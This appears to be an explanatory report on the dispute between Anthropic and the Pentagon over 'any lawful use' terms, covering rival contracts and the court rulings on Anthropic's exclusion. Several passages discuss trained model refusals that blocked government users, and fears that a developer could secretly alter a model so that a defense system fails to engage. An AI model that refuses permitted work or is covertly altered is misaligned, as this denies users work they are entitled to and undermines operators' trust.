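The disagreement began in autumn 2025, while the department and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose website for commercial models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

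Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. At one point the department sent wording that seemed to accept Anthropic's limits. Amodei said it contained exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", according to PPC Land. An exception like that would let the department lift the limit whenever it wanted. This is only Amodei's description of the draft, but it fits the public position of the department, whose spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated that it would accept only terms that allowed all lawful use.

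On 9 January 2026, during these talks, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that extended the demand to every supplier. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services. The order does not distinguish new contracts from existing ones.

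Hegseth also barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and told the CDAO to create benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. A supplier could therefore accept the new contract language and still lose business because of how its model answers questions.

Other parts of the memorandum affect how much protection the word "lawful" gives. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. When a contract has no limits of its own, limits on use depend more on the department's internal rules, some of which the board can waive.

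### Autonomous weapons

No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

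Under the directive, senior officials must normally approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, once before development and again before the military fields it. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. All such weapons need rigorous testing under realistic conditions. The laws of war still apply, so a commander may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

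Lethal autonomous warfare can be lawful. Under a contract clause allowing "any lawful use," the department could build a model into an autonomous weapon if the weapon passed its tests and received approval. Anthropic's ban would have prevented this, so the two sides could not settle the matter by agreeing to obey the law.

The directive is also easier to change than a law, because the department wrote it and can rewrite it without asking Congress. Hegseth did not specify whether his new board could waive parts of it.

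### Surveillance and purchased data

The rules on surveillance are stricter, but they mostly govern how the government obtains information. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 sets conditions for wiretaps and similar collection inside the United States, and Executive Order 12333 governs much of intelligence agencies' other work. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts using the military for domestic law enforcement.

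These rules are weaker where the government can buy the data it wants. Phone apps and websites collect people's locations and browsing habits, and brokers sell the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past phone locations from a phone company. The court did not rule on data for sale. In 2021 the department's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think the ruling required a warrant for purchases. It also said its analysts needed special permission to search data from phones in the United States.

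Until recently the government could buy far more records than its analysts had time to read. A language model can match names across the records of millions of people and summarize each person's life. Each purchase and each search may be legal, yet together they could amount to what most people would call mass surveillance. According to the California court, Amodei told Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

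"Mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition. An official could sincerely believe that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal but that analysing purchased data on them is not mass surveillance. The department could therefore assure developers that it had no plans for mass surveillance without giving up the use that worried Anthropic.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic. It published the main terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added to them on 2 March. The company listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

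The contract's restrictions are narrower than OpenAI's red lines. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but it may not use them to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That clause does not forbid the use if none of the three requires human control of a particular weapon, whereas OpenAI's red line on weapons has no such condition.

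The first version of the surveillance terms had the same weakness. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", to the extent that existing laws and orders already did. This did not rule out monitoring with some constraints, and it was unclear whether data that anyone could buy counted as private.

The March amendment fixed much of this. It provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department agreed that this covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This promise about purchased data appears to go beyond what the law clearly requires. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This is a substantial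 limit, since the NSA is the part of the department best equipped to monitor communications in bulk.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" limit the restriction to intended monitoring. An analyst tracking a foreign suspect may collect a great deal about Americans who have been in contact with that person without setting out to monitor them.

OpenAI said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes in the law would not loosen it. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control of weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. Other parts of the contract may settle the question.

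OpenAI relied on technical controls as well as the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, the company operates and updates the software that checks for forbidden uses, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the department. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment (running the model on the device itself), which the agreement does not allow.

That argument holds for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is weaker for a weapon that stays connected. A model in a data centre could choose the target and send that choice to a simpler guidance system on the weapon. Hegseth's January strategy includes a project to use AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Much of that work could run in the cloud.

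OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The claim is plausible for domestic surveillance, because the amended ban is not limited to "mass" surveillance and explicitly covers purchased data. OpenAI is also more likely to notice misuse if its monitoring works as described, whereas Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. Anthropic's limit on weapons was stronger, because it barred lethal autonomous warfare even where the department's policy allowed it.

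### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that Google agreed in late April to let the department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The deal amended a $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). That amount matches the ceiling of Google's 2025 CDAO agreement. If it is the same contract, the department extended a prototype agreement to classified use without a new competition.

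Under the reported wording, the department should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear whether the oversight phrase applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, mass surveillance with human oversight might be acceptable. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual form for a binding promise. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the text "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

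Google's and OpenAI's agreements also differ in who controls the safeguards. Axios, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. This may matter more than the difference in wording, because a developer that must loosen its filters on request cannot use them to enforce a limit the government disputes.

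Google remained free to decline projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Declining a project keeps Google's engineers from working on that weapon, but it does not limit how the department uses Gemini once it has access.

xAI had accepted the any lawful purpose standard before Google did, according to Fortune (2026). It did not publish its main terms as OpenAI had. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on records about all four developers that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

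| Developer | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Uses allowed by its policy for defense customers | Lethal autonomous warfare barred | Mass surveillance barred | Anthropic cannot see prompts or block them |
| OpenAI, as amended on 2 March 2026 | All lawful purposes | Barred from directing them independently where law or policy requires human control | Intentional domestic surveillance barred, including with purchased data | OpenAI runs and updates them |
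| Google, April 2026, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight | "Should not"; the oversight condition may apply here too | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI, early 2026 | Any lawful purpose | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The policy analysts Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. Under Hegseth's memorandum, all of their contracts should contain the "any lawful use" clause, but their other terms may be very different, as OpenAI's and Google's are. OpenAI had asked the department to offer every developer the same terms it gave OpenAI, but Google's reported terms give the supplier less control.

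### The proposed clause for civilian agencies

The GSA proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require the supplier to grant a licence covering "any lawful Government purpose", which the supplier could not revoke while the contract lasted. The clause would override any conflicting usage policy, including that of a developer that sells its model to the government through a reseller.

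The GSA went further than the Defense Department's memorandum by proposing that the system "must not refuse" to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft would not require the supplier to retrain the model or change its weights. A developer would therefore probably have to switch off a filter that enforced its own policy, but could leave the model's trained behavior unchanged. The draft is unclear about what happens if the model then refuses because of its training. An agency and its supplier could agree on different terms for a particular order, so a developer could still ask for limits.

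After strong objections from industry, the GSA narrowed its proposed AI contract clause in June. The revised version limited the government's licence to each contract's purposes and scope, and to the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency that buys a model to summarise public comments, for example, could not use the same licence for surveillance. The GSA invited comments on the revision until early August.

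The revision gives civilian agencies another way to control use. The contract specifies the task, so the limits on use don't have to come from the developer's general policy or from federal law as a whole. This would be harder for the Defense Department, which often buys models before it knows what it will use them for.

### The government's case

The government's main argument is about accountability for military decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut the budget, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

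Contractual limits on use can cause problems for the military even if nobody suspects that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Suppose a warship's crew uses a model to rank incoming aircraft, and the software can pass the top-ranked target to the ship's guns. The department might call this supervised self-defence, while the developer might call it lethal autonomous warfare. The crew can't wait for lawyers on both sides to agree. Officers may also avoid using the model for lawful tasks well within the limits because they fear breaching the contract, or they may rely on it for a task that they later have to stop.

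Letting suppliers set their own rules becomes harder to manage as their number grows. If eight companies each wrote their own definition of surveillance, staff on a shared platform would have to know which rules applied to which model. One standard clause avoids this. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

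Michael gave an example of what he feared in a court declaration, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and it treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an offer to allow exceptions can still mean that a commander has to phone the company during a battle.

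The government's second example is weaker. Michael said an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object. Adevărul reported that the appeals court in Washington nevertheless accepted the broader argument in September that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations.

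The argument that elected officials should decide these uses is also incomplete. Congress is elected too, and by late April 2026 it had not passed a law on them. Without one, "lawful" largely means whatever the executive branch's lawyers conclude, often in secret. Accountable officials had also accepted Anthropic's limits, since the department had used Claude under them for about a year. They were entitled to want different terms later, which Anthropic did not dispute, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

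### The developers' case

Anthropic had separate reasons for its two limits. It objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models are not reliable enough to control them. Language models can produce answers that their developers did not intend, and the danger is greater when a model acts with little supervision. A clerk may notice and correct a bad summary, but no one can catch a fully autonomous weapon's mistake before someone dies. Anthropic said this use would endanger both American troops and civilians.

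A developer has some standing to make this claim because it trained the model and has seen it fail. In January, Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations. Similarly, an aircraft maker can set a plane's maximum speed without claiming authority over where the air force flies it.

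The department could reply that it does its own tests, as Directive 3000.09 requires, and that a weapon should fail them if Claude is too unreliable for it. That is a good answer if the tests are thorough, but rare mistakes are the hardest to find. Hegseth has also ordered the department to deploy new models within 30 days of release and to treat testing as one of several possible "blockers". A contractual limit gives some protection if the department tests too quickly.

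Anthropic's main objection on surveillance was that the law has fallen behind. The company called mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights". Amodei warned that a model might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, if an analyst asked an AI agent to map a foreign suspect's contacts, the agent might build files on hundreds of Americans who had once emailed one of those contacts.

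Better models would weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, because the failures it fears would become rarer, but would strengthen its objection to surveillance, because a more capable model can extract more information from the same data. The department could reasonably ask Anthropic what test results would end its ban on autonomous weapons. For surveillance, the natural remedy is a law on purchased data. A contract with one supplier is a poor substitute because it covers only that supplier's model and ends when the department switches to another.

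OpenAI shared the concern but accepted the "any lawful use" clause and tried to keep its red lines through added contract language and its own monitoring. It later obtained the March amendment, which shows that the department would accept an explicit limit on purchased data, at least from a supplier that had first agreed to the general clause.

### The Minab school strike

American operations in Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after the government broke with Anthropic. That day, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The department was still using Claude, since the order to stop gave it six months to remove the model. In the first 24 hours of operations, the department struck 1,000 targets using an AI platform that runs Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

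Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the school strike. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said the use would not have violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

His answer is consistent with Anthropic's terms. The company had not barred the department from using Claude to find or rank targets abroad for a person to approve, and it had not specified how carefully that person had to check them. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a given target. A person who approves a machine's suggestion has still made the final decision, whether they spent a few seconds or an hour on it.

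OpenAI's published terms would also have allowed AI-assisted targeting with human approval, as would Google's, according to reports. The two sides' dispute over contract language made little difference to this use, for which the safeguards were the department's own procedures.

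## Refusing a contract term: the exclusion of Anthropic

Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Defense Department switch to another supplier. But in late February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. A federal judge in California set aside one of those designations in August, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other in September.

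### From the ultimatum to the ban

On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. The government did not dispute Heck's account of the meeting, which appears in the California court's August ruling. Hegseth called the company's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable" and did not say that its models were unsafe or insecure. He nevertheless gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses".

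Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defense orders first. Hegseth never used the act, so no court had to decide whether it can override a developer's terms.

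Using the act would have required the government to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while designating the company required treating it as a danger to national security. Rita Lin, the judge in California, later took this as a sign that the department did not really fear sabotage. Her inference is not conclusive, since a department that depends heavily on one supplier may want either to control it or to get rid of it. But it is reasonable, because it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military.

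Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. But he gave the Defense Department and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

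A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. It would also have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, from hosting Claude for anyone.

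Civilian agencies, most of which had no role in weapons or foreign intelligence, began acting within hours. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi and ended the company's OneGov agreement. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency said it was dropping all Anthropic products. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model.

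The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the following day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

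In his memo, Michael called Anthropic "hostile" and warned that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Yet on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The status of Anthropic's existing contracts is unclear. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the department had cancelled them, but the government later argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

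### What the two statutes allow

Congress passed section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, as part of a defense act for 2011. It worried that a global technology industry had left the military open to attack through its suppliers. In a typical case, a foreign intelligence service would hide malicious code in a component that ends up in a command system. The defense secretary may in such a case exclude the supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. Section 3252 does not let the secretary exclude a supplier from other agencies or make defense contractors cut all ties with it.

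Section 4713 of title 41, which covers public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's technology contracts and from subcontracts on work for that agency.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
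| What the exclusion covers | The department's national security systems | The agency's information technology |
| The supplier's right to respond | None in the statute, though the Constitution may require one | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, or as soon as practicable afterwards in an urgent case |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

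Both statutes require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. When a supplier refuses a contract term, an obvious less intrusive measure is to stop buying from it.

Because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out, among other things, that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

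### A temporary split in spring

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. The judges compared the harm to each side without deciding whether the exclusion was legal. They found that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during the conflict with Iran. They also agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic had raised substantial objections.

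The two orders barred Anthropic from Defense Department contracts but let it work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department but could use it elsewhere.

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed to favour the government. Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, openly criticised Hegseth's decision.

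### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes Anthropic's suit as a challenge to an unprecedented designation. Lin heard final arguments on 30 July and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim four weeks later.

Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

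Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". In the formal memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". During the roughly two years that Anthropic's usage limits had applied, the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and never recorded a supply chain concern. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the disagreement became public.

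The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without saying anything publicly. It noted that the company had campaigned on AI safety for years without being punished, and that the government had acted only after the refusal. Lin answered by citing a government filing in which the department said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the term would not have removed the stated risk.

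That filing hurts the government's case but doesn't settle it, because officials could lose trust in a company that refused a term and not regain it if the company later signed. The breadth of the ban is stronger evidence of punishment. Concern about whether military software is reliable does not explain why a housing regulator had to drop Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors and did not defend the order.

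Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Unless the matter was urgent, the government had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before publicly labelling it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Lin saw no urgency, because the department controls when it installs new models.

A hearing could have made a practical difference. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might interfere with a model already in use, and the company could have explained that it had no way to do so.

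Lin held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in negotiations. She also found that the department had broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion of less intrusive measures that the statute requires.

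Lin concluded from the timing that the department's reasons were a pretext. Michael prepared the memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. His email about being "very close" to a deal came two days after he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order, and granted a permanent injunction. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no constitutional power to issue his order, because the company had not argued it fully enough. She also dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. The department can still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

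### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one, in an opinion that Katsas wrote and Rao joined. Anthropic had argued that a supply chain risk must involve hostile intent, citing the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the definition. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority replied that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that the definition depends on what a supplier does to a product, not why.

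Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse certain requests, including requests for help making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and to follow broader principles such as respect for privacy. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also pointed to a recent disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a use of Claude in a military operation. In his view, the department could not be sure that the model would work as needed.

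Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". From an operator's point of view, this is the strongest part of the opinion, because an air defense system that fails to engage an incoming missile leaves people unprotected regardless of the developer's intentions.

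Lin had found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on Claude Gov by technical means. She was referring to models the department had already installed, which Anthropic can't alter. Katsas was considering the next model, which the company could train before delivery to refuse whatever the contract forbids, so the two conclusions only seem to conflict.

There is little evidence that Anthropic would do this to a military model. The known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved a commercial version of Claude, and the department tests each new version before using it. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

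Any developer could supply an altered update. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and the distrust that followed set it apart from other developers.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure would work. A review of every system that used Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain, and the judges let him choose a "clean break". Anthropic argued that ending its contracts in the ordinary way would have avoided labelling it a security threat. The majority doubted that the label had done much harm, since investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion by then. It added that the department could have given the same security reasons when cancelling a contract, with the same effect on Anthropic's reputation.

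The constitutional claims also failed. The majority held that prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards were enough, and that Anthropic had received both, because the department needed to act quickly. It found no First Amendment violation because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The department had kept doing business with the company through the years it advocated regulation.

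### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. When a law lists specific acts and ends with a general phrase, courts often read that phrase to cover only acts of the same kind. A museum rule against "stealing, vandalising or otherwise interfering with" the exhibits would not normally stop a curator from moving them. Because the statute refers to sabotage and malicious functions, she would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deception.

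She thought the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that openly enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. Such a company would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress had meant to protect government systems from dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

The statute's wording partly supports each side. When Congress wrote section 4713, it had section 3252 as a model but replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", which favours the majority's reading. But if "manipulate" covers any change to how a product works, whatever the motive, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage or malicious functions, which favours Henderson's. Her reading would still let the government exclude an American company that secretly tampered with its product.

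### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts applied different statutes, so their definitions of a supply chain risk don't contradict each other. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive on Anthropic's part, but he read Section 4713 as not requiring one.

The two courts applied the same Constitution but reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they reviewed different measures. Judge Lin had to consider Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial ties, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's exclusion of Anthropic from its own supply chain, a narrower measure that is easier to explain as a purchasing decision.

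Both courts also had to decide why Hegseth acted against Anthropic on 3 March. Lin concluded that he was punishing the company for criticising the government in public, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he acted because it had refused a contract term. They also disagreed on whether the department had time to hear from Anthropic first, and whether it had properly ruled out milder measures.

Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The government had appealed her March injunction there, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit later sides with Lin on the constitutional questions, the Supreme Court will have more reason to settle them.

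Anthropic's court victory in California protects its business with civilian agencies but does not restore its access to the Defense Department. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. A majority of those judges must vote for a rehearing, and courts rarely grant one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this request will probably succeed, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, but the other judges can also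 consider the developed argument in Henderson's dissent.

A rehearing would not by itself end the department's exclusion of Anthropic, which would continue unless the full court suspended it. The three-judge panel refused to suspend it in April.

### What a supplier can expect after refusing a term

Under Lin's ruling, a supplier that refuses a term can lose the contract and future orders from that customer. The government can't use section 3252 against the supplier merely for negotiating stubbornly, and can't ban it from working with unrelated agencies to punish public criticism. Officials must normally let a domestic company respond before they give it a damaging security label that takes away its right to compete for federal work.

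Much of a supplier's protection against retaliation depends on evidence of motive, which officials themselves supplied in Anthropic's case. A more careful administration could keep quiet on social media, give the supplier notice and write a memo that mentions only the contract term. Retaliation would then be much harder to prove, even if the motive were the same.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an agency can exclude a supplier under section 4713 even if the supplier's restrictions are lawful, public and well meant. In an urgent case, the supplier may learn of the decision only after it takes effect. The agency must still make a written finding of risk, and the exclusion covers only the agency's own purchases and the work that contractors do for it.

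The lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the majority's reasoning could reach ordinary commercial software, because a company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" its product. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, also criticises the ruling's breadth and the uncertainty it creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). An agency would still have to show that excluding such a company was necessary for national security, but the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on that point.

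A supplier may also lose customers that the exclusion does not cover. Defense contractors have been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It is unclear whether this rules out a payroll or accounting tool that runs on Claude if the staff who use it also work on defense contracts. Some contractors may find it simpler to stop using Claude entirely, which would produce part of the boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order.

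A developer would have the best argument that it has not manipulated anything if it restricts a task only by contract and can show that its model still performs that task. Few frontier developers could argue this about their whole product, because they also train their models to refuse some requests.

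## How much the developers depend on defense customers

Anthropic risked losing an agreement worth at most $200 million when it refused the "any lawful use" clause in February 2026. Spread over two years, an agreement of that size came to roughly 1% of annual revenue or less for three of the four developers. But the government can also affect a developer's income through contractors, suppliers, investors and regulators, and Anthropic estimated that it could lose far more than its sales to government agencies.

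### Shares of revenue

The table compares each 2025 agreement with one year of the company's revenue. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are run rates, which a company usually calculates by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12. Google's is the 2024 revenue of its parent, Alphabet. xAI's is its own forecast for 2025, which Bloomberg reported a month before the award.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Whole $200 million ceiling | Ceiling spread over two years | $2 million obligated at signing |
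|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over $20 billion (late 2025) | Under 1% | Under 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Anthropic | About $9 billion (end of 2025) | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion (2024) | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| xAI | About $500 million (2025 forecast) | 40% | 20% | 0.4% |

The last column comes closest to showing the money the companies could count on. OpenAI's figure had barely changed by March 2026, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. OpenAI's separate $3.5 million agreement with Cyber Command would bring the known total to about 0.03% of its revenue. The one-dollar offers to civilian agencies added almost no revenue.

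xAI is the exception. If the department had used the whole ceiling, it could have supplied a fifth of the company's expected revenue, though the forecast is a rough yardstick. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has much larger revenue but also sells launches and satellite services to the military. SpaceX told investors that good relations with US government agencies were critical to its business, as Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports.

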